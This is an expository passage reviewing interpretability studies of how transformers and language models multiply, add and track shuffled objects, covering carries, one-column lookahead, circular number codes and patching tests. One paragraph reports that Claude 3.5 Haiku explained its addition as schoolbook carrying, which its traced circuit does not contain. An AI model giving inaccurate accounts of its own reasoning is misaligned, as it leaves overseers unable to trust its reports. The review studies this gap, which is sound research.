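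In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) show the effect of overlapping products. They tested a one-layer transformer on five-digit factors and set the middle three digits of the second factor to zero, as in 30007. The two partial products then overlap only in columns 4 and 5. The network got 28.6% and 40.2% of the digits right in these columns, and at least 85% in every other column.

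### Storing pairs of digits and fetching them later

Bai and colleagues then trained the small network with implicit chain-of-thought, a method that shows the working at first and gradually removes it. For 8331 × 5015, the working lists 8331 times each digit of 5015, scaled by the digit's place value, and the total so far: 41,655, then 83,310 (total 124,965), and so on. After each pass through the data, they cut eight more tokens of working, until only the question and the answer remained. The network got all 1,000 test problems right.

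In the first of the network's two layers, a head attends to one digit of each factor and stores the combination at its own position, as in a cache. When the network is about to write an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs it needs. For column 2, these are the digit pairs for a₀b₂, a₁b₁ and a₂b₀, together with the three pairs from the lower columns.

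A head that splits its attention between two digits outputs a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit. The outputs for all digit pairs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from another. If different pairs give sufficiently different averages, the output identifies the pair, and a feed-forward layer can look up the product.

The digits lie roughly at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The coordinates cos(2πn/5) and sin(2πn/5) place each digit n at one of the five corners of a pentagon, so digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, share a corner. A third coordinate, (−1)ⁿ, separates each pair by putting even digits on one pentagonal face and odd digits on the other.

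Bai and colleagues measured the pattern by fitting six terms to the network's values for the ten digits: these three coordinates, a constant, and the slower pair cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10). The median share of variance explained was 0.84 for the input vectors, 0.95 for the output weights of the last feed-forward layer and 0.99 for the final hidden states. Six such terms would explain 0.56 of the variance in ten random numbers on average, so the evidence is strong for the final hidden states and weaker for the input vectors. They also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining terms, but the resulting ten terms can fit any ten numbers.

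### Supplying the running sum

Linear probes indicated that the successful network also encodes the column totals, which Bai and colleagues call running sums. On its own, this would be weak evidence that the network uses them, as *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows. Its transformers received a number, a base and a digit position, and had to return the digit at that position. At the token for the digit position, probes could recover the quotient that a textbook method would calculate. The researchers then replaced what the output positions read from that token with values from another problem. The answer changed when the other problem had a different digit position, but not when it differed only in its number or base, so the outputs were not reading the quotient from that token.

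Bai and colleagues have better evidence that the running sum is what ordinary training lacks. They trained the two-layer network again without any working, and attached a linear readout to each of two heads in the second layer. They added to the usual training loss the mean squared error between each readout and the correct running sum at each of the eight answer positions. With this added term, the network reached 99% accuracy. It again learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first, but then worked inwards and learned column 5 last.

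This shows that a hint about the running sum is enough to get training past the obstacle, at least for this task, but not that the implicit chain-of-thought network computes its answers from the running sum. The two networks also attend differently. In the one trained with the auxiliary loss, a second-layer head attends at once to all the digits needed for a column, so that network has less need to fetch pairs from a cache.

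### Easier problems and other layouts

Ordinary training can succeed. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 300,000 products without intermediate steps. They padded the numbers with zeros to a fixed length and reversed the order of the answer's digits. The network got at least 99% of products right for every combination of lengths up to 12 digits, and 84% for two 15-digit numbers.

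Its training data included many short, easy problems, which may have mattered a great deal. In the 2024 study by Qiu and colleagues, a deeper network with reversed answers got only 8.7% of five-digit products right. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when they added problems whose second factor had one free digit and zeros elsewhere. The 2026 version of that study reports 99.9% for depth and reversal without mentioning the easy problems. Bai and colleagues also used a deep network and this digit order, but all their problems had four-digit factors. Their 12-layer network may therefore have failed as much because of its training data as because of its design.

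Wei goes further and argues that the long-range dependency comes from the layout, not from multiplication itself. Wei's binary multiplier starts from a grid in which the cell in row i and column j already holds aᵢ × bⱼ. At each step, values move one cell diagonally towards an edge, where the products of each place value collect, and the edge cells pass their carries to the next cell. Each step uses only neighbouring cells. A cellular automaton with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, got every sampled product correct at lengths up to 4,096 bits. But the grid supplies all the pairwise products in advance, and the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers. A transformer that reads the digits in a line and has a fixed number of layers has neither advantage, so it still faces the long-range dependency.

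### A space before every digit

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, by Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), reports a simpler remedy. They trained transformers with six layers and four heads on a million products of four-digit numbers, chosen so that products with many carries were well represented. The answers were written highest digit first, without intermediate steps. The network got 1% of whole answers right when the digits were packed together and 89% when a space token separated them.

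Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space gives each answer digit a position used only to predict it. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. In the compact format, that position must also represent the previous digit, whereas in the spaced format it is a space, which they call the digit's prediction slot. Shen and colleagues also put spaces between digits, but only to make the tokeniser treat each digit as one token, so their spaces added no extra positions.

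Another possible explanation is that extra positions give the transformer room for parallel work. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that adding enough meaningless tokens lets transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision compute more functions. The theorem concerns inputs of growing length and doesn't directly cover four-digit factors. Satariyan and colleagues propose putting spaces only in the answer or only in the factors, which would help separate the two explanations.

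The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 89% comes from the best of three runs, and the other two reached 80% and 78%. The compact format had only one run, which isn't enough to show that it always fails, though a gap this large is unlikely to be luck.

In all three spaced runs, the network learned columns 0 and 7 first, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, and finally 3 and 4. This seems to be partly because the middle columns have the most products. The end columns also seem to be easier for other reasons, since the transformers in *Shattered Compositionality* learned from both ends even when they multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, where no column has more than one product. Perhaps this is because the units digit needs no carry and the top of the answer can be guessed well from the leading digits of the factors.

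### The carry as an angle

Satariyan and colleagues plotted the hidden states at each prediction slot along their main directions of variation and found a ring for each column. For column 3, after the fourth layer, the points were ordered around the ring by the incoming carry, so the angle encodes the carry. After the sixth and last layer, the points were grouped by answer digit instead, as one would expect if the network had converted the carry into a digit.

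Problems with no carries, such as 1021 × 1022, filled only short arcs of the rings, while problems with a carry into every possible column, such as 5176 × 9739, nearly closed them. Satariyan and colleagues attribute this to the number of different carry values in each group, not to a change in the code. Each plot comes from a single training run.

### Swapping carries between matched problems

To test whether the network uses these states, Satariyan and colleagues applied activation patching. The answer digit depends on both the column sum and the carry, so if the source and target problems differ in both, a changed digit may come from the column sum. They therefore paired each target problem with the source problem whose column sum was closest, a precaution that addition hardly needs. The column sums matched exactly in 90–96% of cases.

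Suppose the column sum is 120 in both problems, and the carry is 10 in the target and 5 in the source. The target's digit is then 0 and the source's is 5. If the network takes its carry from the patched position, patching should change its answer from 0 to 5. In one test on column 4, patching in the average state of an unmatched group produced the predicted digit in about 10% of cases, compared with 85–95% with matching.

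For column 3, patching the prediction slot after the third, fourth and fifth layers produced the predicted digit in 46%, 67% and 84% of cases. Patching any single position after the first or second layer did so in at most 11%. The researchers don't count the last layer as evidence, because the state there determines the output regardless of what it contains. When they varied the difference between the two carries, the column 3 digit shifted by the predicted amount in 95–100% of cases, so the slot supplies the size of the carry, not just whether there is one.

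Column 4 works differently. Patching its own slot had no effect through the first four layers. Patching column 5's slot had an effect in 36–39% of cases after the third and fourth layers, and patching column 4's own slot had an effect in 15% after the fifth. The network writes the highest digit first, so it reaches column 5 before column 4, but it needs the carry into column 4 to work out the carry into column 5. Satariyan and colleagues conclude that the network assembles the carry into column 4 at column 5's slot and then relays it to column 4's slot. They found a similar relay for column 5.

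Because the matched problems have the same column sum, patching in the source's carry has the same effect as patching in its total, the column sum plus the carry. Pairs whose column sums have different last digits would distinguish the two. Suppose the target has a column sum of 121 and a carry of 10, and the source has 123 and 5. If the slot holds only the carry, the patched network computes 121 + 5 = 126 and writes 6. If the slot holds the total, the network writes 8, the last digit of 123 + 5 = 128.

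Patching shows where the carry is, but not how the network computes it. The researchers have not identified the attention heads that perform the relay. The network might work through the columns one at a time, or it might estimate the carry directly from the combined products of the lower columns. For example, in 9988 × 9897, the products in columns 0 to 2 contribute 56 + 1,280 + 19,900 = 21,236. Dividing by 1,000 and rounding down gives 21, the carry into column 3, without using the carries into columns 1 and 2.

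A slightly wrong estimate would often make the carry one too high or one too low. Almost all the network's remaining errors are of this kind, and most occur in columns 3 and 4. But Satariyan and colleagues point out that the network represents digits on a circle, where a small error in the angle also gives a neighbouring digit.

Other multiplying networks make different errors. In the language model Qwen3.5-2B, Bolton and colleagues found that 92.7% of wrong digits in the tens column had the same parity as the correct digit, against about 44% by chance. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from a Llama and a Gemma model. A code that keeps even and odd digits apart, like the prism, could produce this pattern, but they examined only the models' answers.

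### Whether either network carries

| | Implicit chain-of-thought network | Network with spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 6 |
| Answer order | lowest digit first | highest digit first |
| Whole answers right | 100% | 89% in the best run |
| What it stores | pairs of digits, and probably column totals | the carry or the column total |
| Where | pairs at earlier positions, fetched by the second layer | the space before the digit, or first the space before its neighbour |
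| Main evidence | attention patterns and probes | matched patching |

If carrying means representing the amount that enters a column and using it to choose the digit, the evidence for carrying is stronger in the network with spaces than in the implicit chain-of-thought network. This holds despite the ambiguity in the patching test, because a column total already includes the carry. For the implicit chain-of-thought network, the evidence is clearest for the stored pairs of digits, and a network could add up all the pairs it needs for each column from scratch instead of using a carry.

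Schoolbook carrying also passes the amount from each column to the next higher one, and neither study shows a network doing this. The relay in the network with spaces runs in the opposite direction, from the slot for column 5 to the slot for column 4, because the network writes the highest digit first.

The implicit chain-of-thought network would be easier to test, since it writes the low digits first. A researcher could change its running sum in column 3 of 9988 × 9897 from 301 to 311. This would leave the digit in column 3 at 1 but raise the carry from 30 to 31. The digit in column 4 should then change from 5 to 6 if the network passes the carry on, and stay at 5 if it adds up the stored pairs again.

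## How large language models add

The transformers described so far were trained almost entirely on arithmetic. Large language models are trained to predict text of every kind, and they learn addition from the sums in that text. They may have learned to carry, or they may reach correct answers in another way.

These studies cover sums that a model answers directly. Current systems can also write out the columns one by one or run a program, which avoids most of the difficulty. The models studied came out between 2021 and 2024, and newer ones may add differently.

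The way a model splits numbers into tokens determines how much of a sum it must compute at once. Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma models use one token per digit. For 347 + 231, they write 5 first and can leave the 7 and the 8 for later steps. Meta's Llama 3 represents each number up to 999 as a single token, so it must produce 578 in one step.

### Looking one column ahead

A model that writes the 5 first has to allow for a carry from columns it has not yet answered. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models inspect only the next lower column. Their rule uses t, the sum of the digits in that column, and k, the number of operands. The carry into the lower column is unknown, but it lies between 0 and M, where M is 9k/10 rounded down. The rule works out the outgoing carry for both extremes:

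lowest carry = t / 10, rounded down

highest carry = (t + M) / 10, rounded down.

If the two values agree, the model adds that carry. If they differ, it picks one at random.

With two operands, M is 1. In 147 + 293 the tens digits add up to 13, both formulas give 1, and the first digit is correctly 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255 = 402 the tens digits add up to 9, the formulas give 0 and 1, and the rule writes 3 or 4 with equal probability. The rule guesses only when the tens digits add up to 9, which happens for one random pair in ten, so it gets the first digit right 95% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues give 97.4% because they count the 19 possible digit sums as equally likely, although 9 is the most common.

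More operands allow larger carries, which make more columns ambiguous. With up to ten operands, M equals k − 1, and the rule has to guess whenever the last digit of t is 11 − k or more. The last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the rule guesses in (k − 1)/10 of cases, which is 30% with four operands and 90% with ten. For example, in 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28. The carry into the hundreds column could be 2 or 3, so the rule writes either 8 or 9 as the hundreds digit.

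Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule on five kinds of three-digit sum, with 100 sums of each kind. The table shows the share of sums for which the model wrote the correct first digit.

| Tens column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks; no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Blocks; carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
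| Generates a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Passes; carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Passes; no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The models make almost all their errors on sums where the rule does not determine the carry, but they still do better than the rule there. A model that used only the tens digits could not distinguish the last two rows. If it assumed a carry in 70% of these sums, it would get 70% of one row and 30% of the other right, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. For the three models, the two accuracies add up to 148%, 143% and 174%, so all three must get some information from the units column, though they use it unreliably.

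Random sums lead to the same conclusion. When the tens digits sum to 9, the best possible one-column rule always assumes that no carry arrives from the ones, which is right 55% of the time. The rule therefore gets about 95.5% of first digits right, while Gemma-2-9B got 98.8%.

Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the hidden state when the model writes the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes never read the units digit with more than 24% accuracy, against 10% by chance, and the researchers infer that these models disregard the units. That inference is too strong, because a hidden state could contain the carry out of the units column and still give low accuracy on the units digit. If the carry were all it contained about that column, the most likely units digit would be 0 with a carry and 9 without, and a probe that always gave these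 answers would be right 19% of the time.

With more operands, accuracy on the first digit fell roughly along the curve that Baeumel and colleagues had calculated, from 97% for two operands to 54% for eleven. They treat this curve as an upper limit for one-column lookahead, but it assumes that every guess has an even chance of being right. With four operands, the units column carries at least 1 in 93% of random sums and 3 in only 2%, so a tens-column total ending in 9 will nearly always reach the next multiple of ten and one ending in 7 hardly ever will. A rule that always chose the likelier carry would be right 95% of the time, compared with 88% on the curve. Models that follow the curve do worse than one column of information allows, so limited lookahead can't be the only reason they struggle with long lists of numbers. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few such sums in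 training, at least for eight operands or more.

Llama 3 8B got every sum in the last two rows of the table right, since it has to compute all three digits together. It makes errors at the boundary between tokens. For 111382 + 111634 it writes 223 and then 016, and the final 3 of the first token depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds. Llama 3 70B got this digit right in only 48% of such sums, compared with 67% when the hundreds column itself generated the carry and 79% when there was no carry. Llama 3 8B's accuracy also dropped sharply. These models are thus limited by how far they look beyond the token they are writing, which may cover one column or three.

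### Attention heads that read the next column

If a model uses the next column's digits, it must move them to the position where it writes the answer. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that do this in Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma-7B, all of which use one token per digit.

Researchers built pairs of sums that matched in every column above the one that decides the carry. That column generated a carry in the first sum but not in the second. They copied what each attention head reads from the deciding digit in the first sum into the second. When the deciding column was immediately below the column being predicted, a single head in Mistral-7B raised the probability of the carried digit by up to 52 percentage points. When it was two columns below, the largest effect was about 2 points.

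The attention patterns fit this. While a model writes each digit of the answer, these heads attend to the two operand digits one column to the right. Plotted over the whole answer, their attention forms two parallel staircases, one for each operand.

Wang and colleagues next stopped the two most influential heads from reading the deciding digits. The first three columns of results are for carries generated in the next lower digit column. The last is for carries generated four digit columns lower, with columns in between that pass the carry along.

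| Model | Intact | Two main heads blocked | Random heads blocked | Carry from four columns down, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% | 80.6% |

Most of the new errors were digits missing their carry. For 44 + 28 = 72, a model with this fault would give 6 instead of 7 as the first digit. The models could still add the two digits in a column but no longer added the 1, so the two operations are partly separate, as in the small transformers Kruthoff examined. This is good evidence that these models do carry, at least from the neighbouring column.

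On longer chains, however, Mistral-7B got 30% of the sums right when a carry travelled from four columns down, and 80% of similar sums in which the columns added up to 9 but no carry reached them. These percentages add up to 110%, close to the 100% expected of a model that cannot tell the two cases apart. The totals are 92% for Llama 2 and 118% for Gemma.

Weak attention explains only part of this. When Wang and colleagues increased the heads' attention to the digits that decide the carry, Mistral's accuracy on chains of length four rose from 30% to 42% and Gemma's from 81% to 93%, but accuracy on chains of length ten hardly improved. In another experiment, a separate program worked out every carry and adjusted the heads to match, which raised Mistral's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. Since the program supplied the carries, this gain measures how well the heads can deliver them,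 and the model still had no way to find them itself.

Further training can give a model a head that attends straight to the column where a carry begins. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on data in which 60% of the sums contained a row of passing columns, half of them with a carry and half without. The model kept its staircase heads and developed a new head of this kind. In 233331 + 366671 = 600002, the new head attends to the 7 in the second number. It depends on a second new head, which becomes active earlier, while the model is still reading the question. Disabling either new head cut accuracy from 99.7% to between 50% and 56% when the carry began four columns away, but did not affect accuracy when it began in the next column.

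Here a pretrained model learned something close to the method that Strobl and colleagues use in their proofs about transformers, which looks up the nearest column that does not pass. The short lookahead therefore reflects the sums in ordinary training text more than a limit of the architecture. However, the new method's accuracy fell sharply on numbers longer than those in the fine-tuning data.

### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

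Attention moves the digits, and the feed-forward layers do most of the adding. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) asked whether these layers treat each column separately even in models that read and write several digits at once. They gave Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 three-digit sums without carries and scored every neuron by how well its activation distinguished the digit pairs in one column. A neuron would score highly for the units column if it responded alike to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all end in 7 + 1, but differently to sums with other final digits.

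The researchers then tested the three groups of neurons with activation patching. In the example 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773, and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the top answer to exactly the intended mixture of digits in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

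The groups are distinct, but together they contain an average of 60% of the neurons in each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B. The finding is therefore mainly that neurons specialise by column.

The tens neurons supplied the carry into the hundreds in Gemma-2-9B but mostly not in Llama 3 8B. Both experiments used the base sum 347 + 231 = 578 and the source 347 + 482 = 829, whose tens column generates a carry. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the tens neurons mostly raised the probability of 528, which has the new tens digit but no carry into the hundreds. When the lookahead study made the same kind of replacement in Gemma-2-9B, the probability of starting the answer with 5 fell by 49.6 points and that of starting with 6 rose by 48.8.

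Tokenisation can explain the difference. Llama has to produce the tens digit immediately, so neurons sensitive to the tens column help to write that digit. Gemma is writing only the hundreds digit, so it only needs to know whether the tens column produces a carry. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found no neurons in Gemma that were sensitive to the units at this step, which fits one-column lookahead. But none of their sums had carries, so their search would miss neurons that respond only to a carry from the units in the rare cases where the hundreds digit depends on it. In Llama 3 8B, the experiments show that the carry comes from outside the column's own neurons, but they don't show where it comes from.

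### A rough size and a last digit

A model may not need to carry digits to add whole numbers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes a method for tracing how a large model produces a particular answer. The method builds a replacement model, in which simpler components imitate the feed-forward layers. Each unit of these components, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable property of the text. An attribution graph then shows, for a single prompt, which features influenced other features and the answer.

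Anthropic's researchers applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models from 2024, as it computed 36 + 59 = 95. The graph has two main paths:

- **Size:** features for a number near 36 and one near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The two results combine at the end to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit path works like a lookup in a memorised addition table.

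Neither path has a separate step for the carry from 6 + 9 = 15, so the estimate of the sum's size has to include it. The estimate must fall within five of the true sum to pick out 95 instead of 85 or 105, and 92 is close enough.

This account predicts different errors from schoolbook addition. Dropping the carry in the schoolbook method would give 85. An estimate that was too high would lead to 105, which a dropped carry cannot produce. Counting how often a model errs in each direction on sums with a carry would therefore help tell the two methods apart without looking inside the model.

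The researchers also asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. The graph for the sum contains none of these steps. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights. A model's own description is therefore poor evidence about its algorithm, even when it describes a correct way to add.

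The last-digit path also operates outside arithmetic questions. In the journal *Polymer*, a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the model completed a citation to this volume, the same feature for 6 + 9 was active. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This intervention is stronger evidence for the last-digit path than a graph, which describes an approximate copy of the model on one prompt, but it does not test the estimate of size.

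### Numbers as positions on circles

The two paths need a way to represent "near 92" and "ends in 5" inside the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such representations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums right.

They found that the hidden state for a number a is close to a linear function of nine values: a itself, and

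cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of values places the number on a circle of T steps, like the pentagon that Bai and colleagues found for digits. The term a adds movement along a line, and a circle that moves along a line traces a helix. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total angle | Meaning |
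|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95 or 195 |

The linear part separates 95 from 195. Adding angles on the largest circle includes the carry from the units automatically, so the carry is never represented separately. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles, where neighbours are much farther apart, can correct this error. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly uses separate paths for size and the last digit.

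Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the code by activation patching. They changed the first number in a sum, restored the hidden state for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer, restoring GPT-J's actual hidden state raised the score by 8.34, and restoring only the nine-value approximation raised it by 7.21. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. An approximation fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

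In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two operands' helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm, after an account of how small networks add on a circle. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the evidence is stronger for the calculation's inputs and outputs than for the calculation itself.

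The account has other gaps. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. For dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the nine values worked less well than principal components, so the hidden states probably contain other information about numbers.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces addition in Llama 3.1 8B to a group of neurons in layer 18 that work on circles with the same four periods. Individual neurons specialise in one circle, and the group computes the remainder on each circle in parallel. Llama also uses these neurons for questions about months and weekdays, such as which day comes two days after Friday. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February.

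To test this, Goodfire's researchers moved the neurons' output around all the circles at once, and the month in the answer changed accordingly. But they had to make the circles many times larger than their natural size, so the test shows that the module can determine the answer but doesn't show that it does so at its normal strength. They call their account compelling but incomplete.

### Rules of thumb in single neurons

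*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, had earlier argued that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an overall algorithm. The bag is a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron might respond when the result lies between 200 and 290, another when it leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5. Each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. For 36 + 59, neurons for "90 to 99", "odd" and "a multiple of 5" would be enough, since only 95 fits all three.

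Two of these patterns are the circles of period 2 and 5, and the third is approximate size. A neuron that responds to a position on a circle will look like a rule of thumb when plotted alone. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar connection with their column groups. In Llama 3 8B, a neuron that responds to even results belongs to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group. They inspected only the highest-scoring neurons and describe the analysis as preliminary.

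Estimates of how many neurons matter differ between studies. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 1% of GPT-J's neurons and fixed the rest at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues assigned 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B to their groups. Part of the difference comes from how they chose the neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose them by their estimated effect on the answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues chose them by whether their activity varied with the digits, which can happen in neurons that the model does not need to produce the answer. The models and the lengths of the numbers also differed.

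### Which accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from studying different sums in different models.

| Account | Models | Token format | Main test sums | Part of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-column lookahead | Mistral-7B, Gemma 2, Llama 3 | one digit, or up to three | three-digit, with 2 to 11 operands; six-digit | which carries reach the digit being written |
| Heads that read the next column | Mistral-7B, Llama 2, Gemma | one digit | two operands, with chains of varying length | how digits reach the writing position |
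| Neurons for each column | Llama 3, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 | up to three digits; one in Gemma 2 | three-digit, mostly without carries | how feed-forward layers produce each digit |
| Size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | not compared | two-digit | how partial results give an answer |
| Circles | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | whole numbers | two-digit | how hidden states represent numbers |

The first two accounts fit together because the heads supply the information that the lookahead rule uses. They apply to models that write one digit at a time, where a carry is a separate quantity that researchers can remove. For models that write several digits as one token, the circles show how a sum could be correct without a separate carry. Longer sums would still require carrying from one token to the next, which is where Llama 3 fails most often.

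The account of separate columns and the account of size and last digit conflict, and one experiment on Llama 3 8B bears on which is right for that model. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues took 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced its units neurons with those from 347 + 415 = 762. If the model chose the number ending in 2 closest to its estimate of 578, it would answer 582. If it treated the columns separately, it would answer 572. Across 200 such pairs, the probability rose most for the answers expected from separate columns.

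This is evidence against the closest-number method in Llama 3 8B, but it is not decisive, because the two methods give the same answer for some digits. Counting only the pairs where their answers differ would be a sharper test. The result is also weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model working on shorter sums. The equivalent test there would be to swap the last-digit feature for one that makes the nearest number fall in another ten.

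## Tracking shuffled objects: rival algorithms told apart by their signatures

Tracking a few shuffled objects is a cleaner test case than addition in large language models. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) listed four algorithms a transformer could use for this task, worked out the signature of each, and checked which signatures trained models showed.

The input is a sequence of permutations, each of which rearranges a fixed set of objects. After each permutation, the network must output the current arrangement, also called the running product. For example, suppose three objects start in the order ABC, L swaps the objects in the first two places, and R swaps those in the last two. The order of the permutations matters, because L followed by R gives BAC and then BCA, while R followed by L gives ACB and then CAB.

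A finite-state transducer can track shuffled objects with one state per arrangement, which makes six states for three objects and 120 for five. Unlike an addition column that generates or blocks a carry, a permutation never erases the effect of earlier inputs, because it can always be undone. A network therefore can't find the current arrangement by looking up the last input that set the state.

Part of the answer does not depend on the order in which the permutations are applied. Every permutation can be written as a series of swaps, and the number of swaps is always odd or always even for a given permutation, which is called its parity. With three objects, the odd permutations are the three single swaps. The even ones are "no change", the left rotation (ABC to BCA) and the right rotation (ABC to CAB). A sequence has odd parity if it contains an odd number of odd permutations, so a network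 can find the parity by counting them, as in the streaming parity task. For three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible arrangements to three.

### Four ways to combine eight permutations

Suppose the input is L, R, R, L, L, R, L, R, which takes ABC to CAB.

The sequential algorithm adds one permutation per layer. Position 1 holds BAC from the start. In the first layer, position 2 reads BAC and applies R to get BCA. In the second layer, position 3 reads BCA and applies R to get BAC. Position 8 holds CAB after seven layers.

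The parallel algorithm takes a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. For three objects, it needs only two counts, the net rotation and the number of Ls. Any permutation equals a rotation (or none) followed by L (or nothing). L has no rotation, and R is a right rotation followed by L. A rotation reverses direction if an odd number of Ls come before it. In the example, the rotations come from the Rs at positions 2, 3, 6 and 8, which have one, two, five and seven Ls before them, so they count as left, right, left and left. These add up to two left rotations, which equal one right rotation. The eight Ls cancel, so the answer is CAB.

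Attention can count in a single step by averaging over all earlier positions, so the depth need not grow with sequence length. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a fixed number of layers is enough for a large class of finite-state machines. Tracking all permutations of five objects falls outside this class. On that task, a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width would fail on long sequences unless two classes of circuits that theorists conjecture to be different are the same.

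The associative algorithm is a scan like the one for carries. Each position stores the combined effect of a stretch of permutations, and each layer doubles the length of the stretch:

| After layer | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inputs 1–2: left | inputs 3–4: right | inputs 5–6: left | inputs 7–8: left |
| 2 | inputs 1–2: left | inputs 1–4: no change | inputs 3–6: no change | inputs 5–8: right |
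| 3 | inputs 1–2: left | inputs 1–4: no change | inputs 1–6: left | inputs 1–8: right |

Odd-numbered positions work the same way. Three layers are enough for a sequence of eight permutations, and seven are enough for a hundred. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine in this way, using a number of layers that grows logarithmically with sequence length. Adding layers can also reduce the width needed. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove that the two-layer networks they study need a width that grows exponentially with the number of elements, while a network that combines neighbouring pairs needs only logarithmically many layers.

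In the fourth algorithm, the network first finds the parity at every position by counting, in a few early layers, and then uses a scan to work out what the parity leaves open. In the example, even parity narrows the order to ABC, BCA or CAB, and the scan picks out CAB. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for such a method, and they do not specify how the network combines the information that parity leaves out.

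### What each algorithm predicts

Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They ran a model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first permutation. They then reran the copy, but after a chosen layer they replaced the hidden states at positions 1 to k with those from the original sequence. If this restored the original answer, those positions contained everything about the first permutation that the final answer still depended on.

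In the associative algorithm, the first permutation reaches position 8 through positions 2 and 4. Restoring two positions is therefore enough after the first layer, but four are needed after the second and all eight after the third. In the sequential algorithm, the first permutation's effect moves up one position per layer. In the parallel algorithm, it moves directly to the last position.

The researchers also trained linear probes at every layer to read the running product and its parity. For the eight permutations, the predictions are:

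| Algorithm | Positions to restore after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Running products a probe can read after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | improves with the state probe or not at all |
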